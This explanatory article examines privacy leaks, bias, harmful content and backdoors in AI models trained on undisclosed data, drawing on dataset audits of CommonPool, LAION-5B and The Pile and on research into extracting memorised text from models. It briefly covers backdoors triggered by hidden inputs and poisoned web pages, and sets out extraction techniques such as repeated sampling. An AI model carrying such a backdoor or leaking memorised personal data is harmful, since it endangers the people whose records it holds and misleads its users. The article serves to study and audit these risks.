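# Privacy, bias, harmful content and backdoors in models trained on undisclosed data

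## What is an opaquely trained model, and what is the argument against trusting one?

An opaquely trained model is an AI model whose training data outsiders cannot examine. Most of the AI that people use fits this description, including the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and most of the models that companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download. Critics say that these models probably leak personal data, that they repeat prejudices about groups of people, that they produce harmful content, and that they may contain backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They also say that nobody can rule out these faults by examining the finished model.

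### How developers make a language model

Most of the argument concerns language models, AI systems that take in and produce text. Developers begin with a corpus, the body of text from which the model will learn. Most of it comes from the web. Developers either run a crawler, a program that visits pages and copies them, or take text from an existing archive such as Common Crawl. They also buy licences from publishers, reuse customers' conversations with their products, pay people to write examples, and generate text with other models. They then use software to remove duplicates, gibberish and some of the pages that look abusive or private. The remaining text is the training data.

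The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software feeds the function a stretch of text, and the function returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the function gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, the software records a penalty of −log *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The software then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

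This procedure doesn't distinguish good text from bad. Predicting the slur in a racist post lowers the penalty just as predicting the end of a proverb does, and if somebody's phone number appears often enough, storing it is an effective way to predict it. The procedure also keeps no record of where anything came from. Each document makes small shifts to an enormous number of weights, and in each weight those shifts are added to the shifts from a great many other documents.

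A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it is not much use as an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients, which include sample instructions with good answers, safety examples, pairs of answers marked to show which is preferred, and practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for success. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that is heavy in code and mathematics. Post-training teaches the model to refuse some requests, but by adjusting the same weights that pretraining set.

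### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A developer can separately publish or withhold a model's weights, its training data, and its pipeline (the code and settings that turned the data into the weights). Zingg and colleagues sorted the models of October 2026 by which of these were published, and most fall into three groups.

| Kind of model | Weights | Training data | Pipeline | Examples |
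|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Secret | Secret | Secret | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Amazon's Nova |
| Open-weight | Public | Secret | Secret | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Fully open | Public | All or most of it public | Public | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 |

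A few models don't fit any one row. The developers of Spain's ALIA published the pipeline but not the data, while Zyphra did the reverse with Zamba2. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model with secret weights and public data.

Closed and open-weight models are both opaquely trained, although the word "open" suggests otherwise. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, alter it and study its internal activity, but having the weights doesn't give them the training data. These models are heavily used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, showing that eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 were open-weight. Mozilla also reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

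The term "fully open" is also imprecise. Zingg and colleagues count a model's data as open if the developer publishes a large portion of it. Hugging Face withholds a small fraction of the data for SmolLM3, and Nvidia withholds material that it has no right to redistribute. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text, and the pages at those addresses can change or disappear. Even when a developer publishes every word of a corpus, some of the text may have been generated by an opaque model.

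### How much developers disclose

The broadest measurement of this secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have run since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products build.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored thirteen companies on a hundred yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover what went into the company's flagship model, such as data, computing power and labour, thirty cover the model itself, and thirty-six cover its use after release. A company earns a point for disclosing enough about a topic, even if what it discloses is bad, so the index doesn't measure how safe the models are.

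The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM came top with 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The two averages are hard to compare directly because the team had rewritten its criteria. Of the hundred indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and several of the revised ones were stricter. The team had also added four companies, all of which landed in the bottom half. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own web page, gives a fairer comparison of the nine companies that appear in both years, of which seven fell and two rose. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. But these companies were also scored on the new criteria, so the exact size of the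 decline is uncertain.

The results on training data are more reliable evidence, because they were poor in all three editions. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data: which public datasets it used, whether it crawled the web and how site owners could opt out, what it licensed, and what it took from its own users. The average company met 31% of them. Five more cover the data's properties: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether the description would allow an outsider to replicate it. The average company met 15% of these, and eight of the thirteen companies met none, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. IBM met all five, and without it the average is about 8%. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, met 92% of the indicators on how it acquired its data but none of those on the data's properties.

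DeepSeek and Alibaba publish model weights but still scored only 32 and 26 overall. The index leaves out universities and non-profits, which produce most fully open models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, partly fill this gap by applying the 24 indicators that bear on pretraining to 41 releases from 17 model families. Open-weight releases met 5.19 of the 24 on average, and fully open or reproducible ones met 16.07. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this difference is built in, because they grouped the releases partly by whether data and code were available. Among the 27 open-weight releases, developers gave the size of the corpus for 23, but they adequately named the public datasets used for only one and gave an adequate breakdown by subject for none.

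Disclosure also does not tend to increase from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the score fell in eleven, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and the share each contributed, but its later reports have no equivalent list. Several DeepSeek releases scored 6, and the ones after them scored 5, 4 and 3.

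Wan and colleagues attribute developers' secrecy about training data to competition and to copyright lawsuits, in which any list of sources could become evidence. They also observe that the whole industry faces these pressures, yet IBM met every indicator on how it built its model while Midjourney and Mistral met none, which suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice.

### Where the argument comes from

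Researchers worried about undocumented data before chatbots became popular. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues noted that electronics manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended use. They proposed that datasets come with a similar document explaining why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and which uses to avoid. Wan and colleagues cite the proposal among the research behind the index's original indicators.

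In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of ever larger language models, Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues extended this worry to datasets that are both undocumented and too large to document after the fact. They called the developer's position "documentation debt". Without documentation, they argued, nobody can study the data to reduce its known problems or discover unknown ones. That includes the developer, which can keep its corpus secret from the public and still have only a vague idea of what is in it.

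In 2024 the question split the open-source software movement. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, which requires programmers to make the human-readable source code available. On 28 October 2024, amid controversy, it announced an equivalent for AI (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). The Open Source AI Definition requires developers to release the weights and the complete training code, but for the data it requires only "data information": a complete description of all the training data, a list of the publicly available data and where to get it, and a list of the data other parties supply, including for a fee. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can keep the data itself private if they cannot lawfully share it.

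The security writer Bruce Schneier thought it made no sense for the definition of open source AI to allow secret training data. For a neural network "the training data is the source code", wrote Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, so allowing secret data amounts to allowing secret source code. He proposed the label "open weights" for models with secret training data. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected that the definition did not let the public reproduce the process of building a system. Kühn was less sure of the remedy. He did not know whether respecting users' rights requires developers to train only on public, freely licensed data, and he expected the answer to take at least a decade.

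The version of the complaint most relevant to safety appeared in *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a discussion post on the definition's draft. The post compares a model released without its training data to old freeware, which people downloaded without the source code and ran at their own risk. It also mentions backdoors that survive later training. It concedes, as critics tend not to, that businesses can reasonably deploy models from firms like Meta and Mistral, because those firms have reputations and regulators to consider and because so many people use the models that some faults will surface. On this view, the danger lies in the many small releases from unknown developers.

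The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of answers to common questions, rejects the comparison with source code. Programmers write the Linux kernel line by line, other programmers can read those lines, and anyone can rebuild the program from them. A language model acquires its behaviour during training, often in ways its own makers cannot predict or reliably repeat. The organisation also had practical reasons. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, privacy law protects personal information, and a rule that demanded all the data would confine open-source AI to a small niche. Its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, replied under Schneier's post that the definition does not permit secret data at all, since developers must release everything they can legally share. (The text of the definition is milder than that: it requires a listing of public data, not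 a copy.)

The two sides largely wanted different things. The Open Source Initiative asked what a programmer needs in order to *modify* a model, and concluded that code and weights matter more than the original corpus. That may well be right, but whether a model is safe to run is a different question. A description of the data, however detailed, contains only what the developer knows and chooses to write down. If a stranger slipped a few hundred poisoned pages into the crawl, the description will not include them.

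### The argument set out in steps

Put together from these sources, the case against trusting an opaquely trained model has four premises.

1. Text gathered from the web on a large scale contains personal information, prejudice about groups of people, harmful material such as abuse and dangerous instructions, and possibly pages that somebody planted in order to change how models behave.
2. Training carries some of this into the model, as memorised passages, learned associations, harmful abilities or backdoors.
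3. Developers filter their data, but filters miss things, and outsiders who cannot see the data cannot check how much got through.
4. The weights do not reveal what went into them.

The conclusion is that an unexamined model carries risks which nobody outside the developer can measure.

All four premises are empirical, and each could be true of one kind of fault and false of another. Only one of them, that outsiders cannot check the filtering, is specific to opaque models. The makers of OLMo and Apertus draw on the same dirty web as OpenAI, their models are trained in the same way, and publishing a corpus does not make a model's weights easier to read. The argument's practical force therefore depends on how much outsiders could learn from the data if they had it.

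The conclusion is too strong. Outsiders can learn a lot about a model by questioning it, even without seeing the corpus, though how much they learn depends on the fault. Bias tends to show up in ordinary answers, so a tester with enough well-chosen questions can detect it. Leaks of personal data are harder to rule out, because one memorised phone number proves that a model leaks, but failing to find one proves little. Backdoors are the hardest to detect, since a tester who does not know the trigger could ask a million questions and see nothing wrong. A more defensible conclusion is that outsiders can often demonstrate a fault in an opaquely trained model but can rarely rule one out.

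### Does secrecy cause the faults or hide them?

Critics often conflate the claim that secrecy makes the faults more likely with the claim that it makes them harder to find, though the evidence for the two is quite different.

The argument that secrecy makes faults more likely is mostly about incentives. A developer who expects strangers to search the corpus has a reason to clean it first. Zingg and colleagues accept that legal and ethical worries may make open developers more careful about what they train on. They also mention the view that even a small added risk of detection discourages dishonesty, though they doubt that this deters much while detection remains so poor. However, the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a note on an earlier draft of the definition, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and others probably trained on the same questionable material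 that critics have found in The Pile and Dolma, two public corpora. If so, the secret corpora are about as dirty as the public ones. Closed developers can also train on proprietary material whose owners would never agree to its publication, and some of that may be cleaner than the web. None of this is a measurement. To settle the question, somebody would have to compare fault rates in models trained on secret and public data while holding size, filtering and post-training constant, and the secrecy makes that comparison difficult.

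The claim that secrecy makes faults harder to find is much easier to defend. Outsiders can search a corpus for a name, a slur or a home address only if it has been published. According to the Open Source Initiative's note, proving what went into a proprietary model costs far more, which penalises honesty because developers who publish their data are the easiest to accuse or sue. Secrecy also distorts the public evidence, since people will find faults mostly in the corpora they can read, and a secret corpus can look clean merely because nobody has examined it.

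An opaquely trained model and its hidden corpus may be perfectly sound, but users cannot check the corpus and have to rely on the developer's word or on tests of the model's behaviour. Publishing the corpus would help them check. It would help less than the comparison with source code suggests if Zingg and colleagues are right that modern corpora are too large to inspect in depth and that outsiders cannot confirm which data produced a given set of weights.

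## What do audits of public web datasets find in them?

Outsiders cannot search the text and images that OpenAI or Google used for training, so the evidence about what web data contains comes from datasets that anyone can download. Researchers build most of these from Common Crawl, which many commercial developers also use. The datasets are too big to read in full. CommonPool, one of the largest, has 12.8 billion entries, and checking one per second without a break would take about 400 years. Auditors therefore either draw a random sample, which lets them estimate how common something is in the whole dataset, or search where they expect to find problems, which gives only a minimum count.

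### Personal documents and faces in CommonPool

A research team released DataComp CommonPool in April 2023 so that academics could study how to assemble better image datasets. Each entry contains an image's web address and caption, along with some technical data. The team distributed no images, so users run a script that fetches them from the original sites. The addresses come from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022. The curators warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data and said they meant it for research, though its licence permits commercial use. By 2025 people had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times.

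*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited a random sample of 12.8 million entries, one-thousandth of the dataset, downloaded in April 2025. The researchers used software to extract text from the images, then ran that text and the captions through Presidio, Microsoft's detector for names, card numbers and other personal details. Because Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, they used it and keyword searches only to find candidates, and counted a document only after looking at it themselves.

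Researchers auditing CommonPool found pictures of credit cards with names and security codes, US driving licences, social security numbers, and passports from several countries, but gave no total. They also found birth certificates, though most belonged to celebrities, and US states often make such records public. Some people had apparently posted their own documents. The researchers traced one social security number to a military document on a social media account in the holder's name. CommonPool linked to a copy on a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

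The team did count résumés, starting with a keyword search that returned 3,770 entries. Of these, 3,634 still downloaded, and 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. The team then looked for the person behind each one, and accepted a match only if a public profile or news article shared at least three details with the document, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. That left 168 documents. The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so scaling up gives 168,000 for the whole. A count of 168 typically varies by about 13 (its square root) from one random sample to another. After allowing for this and for making several estimates at once, Hong and colleagues put the total between 136,000 and 200,000 with 95% confidence.

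That range covers images, not people, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. In other respects it is an underestimate, because the team's check excluded genuine applicants with no public profile and its searches focused on English. Of the 168 résumés, 112 gave a physical address, and at least 11 of those were home addresses. Some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Others gave contact details for referees.

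The captions and technical data also contained personal information. In 142 entries, the text linked a full name to a religion, a race or ethnicity, or a sexual orientation. Another entry showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. Many photographs still contained data the camera had recorded. Of 5,000 images with location tags that the team re-examined, 28.6% gave precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also gave somebody's full name.

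Much of this information was already public, sometimes by choice, as when a job applicant posts a résumé for strangers to read. Hong and colleagues argue that people share information for a particular purpose, and that most of the résumés whose history they could trace went online before 2022, when few people could have expected an AI developer to collect them. Their audit shows that the information is in the dataset, but not whether models repeat it.

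CommonPool's curators tried to protect privacy, mainly by blurring faces. They ran the SCRFD face detector on the images and published the position of every face it found. The download script blurs those areas unless the user turns blurring off. SCRFD found about 91% of faces in the curators' own tests. To see what it missed, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition detected a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD detected none. The team checked all 1,445 and found real human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face in 234.

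A rate of 854 in 100,000 across 12.8 billion entries gives about 109 million images, with the team's 95% interval running from 100 to 119 million. The true figure is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out faces that both detectors missed and group photographs in which SCRFD detected only some of the faces.

A hundred million faces remained unblurred, but SCRFD missed only a few per cent of the images that contained faces. It marked at least one face in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images. Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 square pixels (a square of 20 by 20) and would be hard to recognise. But of the 854 images with missed faces, 52 came with a name and 48 showed a child under 13. The missed faces were also darker and apparently younger on average than the ones SCRFD caught. The darkness might reflect lighting or skin tone, which the audit could not separate.

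The more serious gap was that the curators used no tool to strip identity numbers, email addresses or names from the captions. Blurring a face does little to protect someone whose name is in the caption. People can ask for their own images to be removed through a search tool on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the dataset, but only if they suspect that they are in it. Hong and colleagues do not report that CommonPool was withdrawn or cleaned after their audit. They urged US state attorneys general to investigate companies that use such data.

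### Child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B and NudeNet

CommonPool was a follow-up to LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion image links that the German non-profit LAION had compiled from Common Crawl in much the same way. The makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen trained image generators on parts of LAION-5B. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of technology, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

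Child abuse images are so rare in the dataset that a random sample would have been almost useless, and the law prevents researchers from looking through such images themselves. Thiel began with the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit. He sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A Canadian child-protection charity with authority to view the material checked the matches. He then extended the search to similar entries. According to 404 Media, he found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

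These numbers don't give a rate for the dataset because of how Thiel chose the images. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and guessed that the real total was two to five times what he had found. He said the material got past LAION because the organisation had filtered its images with a general-purpose image model and a list of unwanted keywords, some of them badly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that such a model has not learned to recognise. Thiel argued that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset if it had consulted a child-protection organisation.

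LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. According to its own account (LAION, 2024), it compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links, supplied by the Canadian charity and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a further list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. Publishing a list of the deletions would have helped people find the images, so LAION hid these links among tens of millions of harmless entries that it removed at the same time.

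LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for exact copies of images that the organisations had already catalogued. The fingerprints LAION used change completely if anyone resizes or recompresses a picture. Of the 3,114 fingerprints that Thiel supplied, only 1,714 matched anything in the dataset. So the clean-up doesn't disprove Thiel's guess, though he had little basis for it except his experience. LAION conceded that the best current filters are not reliable enough on their own, and recommended that everyone who builds datasets from the web use the charities' lists.

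Cleaning the list did not change the models that developers had already trained. Thiel estimated in 2023 that thousands of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were in circulation, and he knew of none that had been withdrawn.

In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported a similar discovery in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity-detection software. The centre, which had also checked Thiel's matches, combined image matching with manual review and found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims already known to the authorities or the centre. The 680 images are roughly one in a thousand, a far higher rate than any reported for LAION-5B, but NudeNet's makers had drawn heavily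 on pornographic sites. The centre looked only for material it already knew, so the count is again a minimum.

The collection had been online since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier built from it. The centre sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, the site that offered it, and the images are no longer available there.

Beyond removing abuse images, Thiel suggested that future datasets might exclude either explicit images or all images of children, so that a model could not learn to combine the two. Excluding all images of children may not be possible, because Cretu et al. (2025) found that current detection methods cannot remove every one from a dataset.

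### Hateful captions in LAION

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, examined captions instead of pictures, and asked whether a larger dataset contains proportionally more hate. They compared LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries, with LAION-2B-en, the English portion of LAION-5B, which has about two billion. Taking 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the two datasets gave them 3.2 million captions from the smaller and 12.8 million from the larger. A classifier trained to recognise racism and misogyny then gave every caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their main measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold:

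Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions above the threshold) ÷ (captions sampled)

The rate of hateful speech was 0.6% in the smaller dataset and 0.7% in the larger. The rates were 0.2% and 0.25% for targeted speech, and 0.03% and 0.04% for aggressive speech. Birhane and colleagues put the overall increase at nearly 12%. If the 0.7% rate holds across all of LAION-2B-en, it amounts to about 14 million captions.

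These rates depend on what the classifier counts as hateful. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a headline saying that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while taxes destroyed American jobs. Many people would call that headline hostile but not hate speech. The comparison between the two datasets is more reliable, because the same classifier scored both and the samples were large.

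It is less clear that size caused the increase. Between the two releases, LAION lowered the minimum similarity score between captions and images from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this change and also suspect that LAION drew on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. A bigger dataset built to the original standard might have been no more hateful than the first.

They also tested whether LAION's labels for sexually explicit images would catch the hateful captions, and found that some remained even under strict filtering. The labels describe the image, and an innocuous image can have a hateful caption. LAION's 2024 clean-up targeted sexual and abusive images, not hateful captions.

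### Personal data in text corpora, and what filters take out

Auditors mostly search text corpora for patterns, such as the @ sign and domain of an email address or the ten digits of a US phone number, which a program can look for across billions of documents. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten corpora this way. Their software detected 70.2 million phone numbers and 1.1 million IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) in RedPajama, a public imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model. Phone numbers were the most common kind of personal data it detected across the ten corpora.

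Later work has cast some doubt on that ranking. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran the same software on The Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens. They checked a sample of the results by hand and found that almost none of the phone numbers were real. Many other ten-digit strings can look like phone numbers. For example, 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, begins with 214, a Dallas area code.

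Subramani and colleagues then wrote better detectors, which also look at the surrounding text for signs that a number is something else, such as a part number. They estimated how many results of each type were genuine by checking 250 by hand and multiplying the genuine share by the total for that type.

| Personal data in The Pile | Strings detected | Estimated genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million |
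| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 |
| The same, written with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 |

The estimates account for false alarms but not for anything the detectors missed. They also cover only data with a fixed format, which excludes text such as a paragraph about a named person's divorce or illness, because it contains no pattern for a program to match. Elazar and colleagues' figure for RedPajama may be more reliable than the recount suggests, since they did their own manual checks and judged their phone detector more than 80% accurate on five of the ten corpora.

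Detectors that are unreliable for auditing are also unreliable for filtering. Ai2 used Elazar and colleagues' detectors to find and mask personal details in Dolma, the public corpus on which it trained its first OLMo models. The detectors cannot recognise a phone number written with the +1 country code, so they would have left such numbers unmasked, and they may have masked many harmless numbers.

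Passwords and access keys are even harder to filter, because many are just random characters. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Dolma still contains tens of thousands of random-looking strings, such as cryptocurrency wallet addresses and hashes (short codes that a program computes from a file), despite several rounds of aggressive cleaning. This is indirect evidence, since hashes and wallet addresses aren't secret. But a filter that misses them will probably also miss an access key that somebody pasted into a public forum, unless the key has a format that the filter's designers anticipated.

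Filters can also remove text that ought to stay. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a heavily cleaned extract of Common Crawl. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that they stressed the need to document what the filters had excluded as well as what remained. One reason to do so is that filters wrongly remove some groups' writing more often than others'. Birhane and colleagues cite research showing that classifiers trained on standard hate-speech datasets label tweets in African-American English as abusive at a substantially higher rate. A developer who cleans a corpus with such a classifier will remove more of what Black Americans write, including much that is harmless, and the remaining text won't show that anything is missing.

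Most audits of text still rely on small samples, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), which describes indexing the public corpus FineWeb so that auditors can search it for problematic content. Small samples cannot reliably capture the different forms that harmful content may take in different languages, the report adds. Hong and colleagues searched for personal details largely in English, and the captions that Birhane and colleagues examined were also largely in English.

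### What the public datasets imply about secret ones

Hong and colleagues think other large datasets scraped from the web probably carry similar risks. Thiel told Hendrix he suspected other image generators had the same problem "to varying degrees". The main reason is that a company that crawls the open web will come across the same hosting sites, forums and blogs as Common Crawl does.

In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) disclosed that Amazon had sent the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children reports of hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images that it had found while vetting data for its AI models. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI* (2026), an official at the center called the volume an outlier and said it raised questions about where the data came from.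 Some of the alarm rested on a misunderstanding. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that Congress and regulators overestimated how many reports concerned AI-generated images, when Amazon's came from checking its training data.

Amazon later published corrected figures in its transparency report for 2025. Its software had flagged 1,098,047 of the billions of items it scanned from the public web. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of these as abuse material and found that the other 99.60% were false alarms, so Amazon retracted those reports. Amazon doesn't say how many billions of items it scanned, so the exact rate can't be calculated. But a few thousand confirmed items among billions is broadly in line with the 2,236 suspected links among LAION-5B's 5.8 billion.

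Amazon says that it removed all 1,098,047 items before training, so its training corpus was cleaner than the web it came from. This kind of over-filtering does developers almost no harm, since losing a million harmless pictures out of billions barely affects a model. It was a much greater burden on investigators, who received about 250 reports for every genuine image. The figures don't measure how much the software failed to detect.

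Closed developers may therefore do better than LAION did in 2022, at least with abuse images, because charities maintain lists of known ones. No such list exists for résumés, hospital photographs or contemptuous captions. Filters have to recognise those from their appearance or wording, and filters of that kind worked imperfectly in CommonPool and Dolma. A large company can afford better detectors than an academic team, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it uses them. Thiel thought the makers of later Stable Diffusion versions had chosen their data more carefully, and noted that they had also become less open about it.

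The public audits are therefore good evidence that raw web data contains personal documents, abuse and hate, but weak evidence of how much remains in any particular company's corpus. Their age adds to the uncertainty, because CommonPool's links date from 2022 or earlier and many site owners have asked AI crawlers to stay away since 2023. A developer that respects those requests will collect a different slice of the web.

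The audits cannot show what is in data that never appeared on the open web. Dodge told Scientific American that crawlers can reach almost anything that is not behind a login page, but they cannot read a private social media profile. The audits also don't cover licensed material or customers' conversations with chatbots. Hong and colleagues cite research that found personal information in people's exchanges with ChatGPT, and people may well tell a chatbot about an illness or a debt that they would never post on a public page.

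## How much personal data can be drawn out of a trained model?

A model doesn't always reproduce the personal data in its training corpus, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge in their audit of CommonPool. A large corpus contains trillions of tokens, and the model's weights can store only a small part of it word for word. Since 2020, researchers have measured which parts models keep and how hard those parts are to extract.

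### Why a model stores some text word for word

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that memorising the whole corpus is the ideal solution to the training task, because a model that had learned exactly what follows every passage would have the lowest pretraining penalty, −log *p*. A real model has too few weights for that, so it mostly learns patterns that help with many documents, such as grammar. But no such pattern predicts a phone number, so training tends to store the digits if the number appears often or the model has spare capacity.

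Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had memorized a small number of passages from its training text. Many researchers had thought that large models were safe from this because they don't overfit, meaning that they predict new text almost as well as their training text. GPT-2's average loss, a measure of prediction error, was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text, but this average hid the few passages it had learned perfectly.

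"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" measured the effect of repetition using a web page in GPT-2's corpus that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them hundreds of times. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, but none of those the paper lists with 17 or fewer appearances. The medium version reproduced fewer links, and the smallest reproduced none without extra help.

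How much can be extracted also depends on the prompt. Given only the opening digits of pi, GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits correctly. When the prompt also mentioned pi by name, the same model produced the first 799. A failed extraction attempt may therefore only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

### What counts as extraction

In the usual test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training corpus, called the prefix, and lets it generate 50 more, taking the most probable token at each step. If these match the rest of the passage exactly, the tester counts the passage as extracted. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on The Pile, using 10,000 passages from the part of that corpus containing emails from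 the energy company Enron. The model with one billion weights completed 0.76% of the passages, the one with 2.8 billion 1.3%, and the one with 12 billion 3.07%.

Chatbots usually don't take the most probable token every time. They sample from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a user can ask again. Let *q* be the probability that one sample reproduces a particular record. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each of the record's tokens in turn. For a 50-token record, a probability of 0.99 at every step makes *q* about 0.6, while 0.9 at every step makes it about 0.005. One sample misses with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent samples all miss with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so:

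Probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose *q* is 0.001. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. For small *q*, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/*q* attempts.

Repeated sampling finds passages that are missed by the usual test, which always takes the model's top-ranked token. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the largest Pythia model ranked a correct token second at one step, so the usual test failed there, but sampling reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time. Sampling could eventually extract 9.04% of passages from the 2.8-billion-weight model, nearly seven times the share extracted by the usual test. *PII-Scope* (2024) reports a similar effect for personal details. Repeated queries raised extraction rates by 1.3 to 5.4 times, depending on the method, and 256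 queries with the true prefix extracted 39.0% of the details.

Someone who samples a model a thousand times may get hundreds of wrong answers along with the right one, and then has to work out which is right. That is feasible for a phone number or a card number, because a thief can try each one.

By the same formula, a model's weights can contain traces of a record that nobody could retrieve by prompting the model. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a newer book by the same author, which could not have been in the training data. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to come out within 100,000 attempts. A passage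 that only just met the standard, with *q* around 10⁻²¹, would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues carried out the first large extraction of training data from a general-purpose language model. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, then looked for passages that were much more predictable to GPT-2 than to a smaller model or a file-compression program. They picked 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI checked them against the secret training corpus and confirmed that 604 were memorised. Of those, 46 named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, 16 for businesses and 16 for private people. About one memorised passage in 38 therefore gave a private person's contact details. This rate doesn't apply to GPT-2's ordinary output, because the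 team had searched specifically for memorised text.

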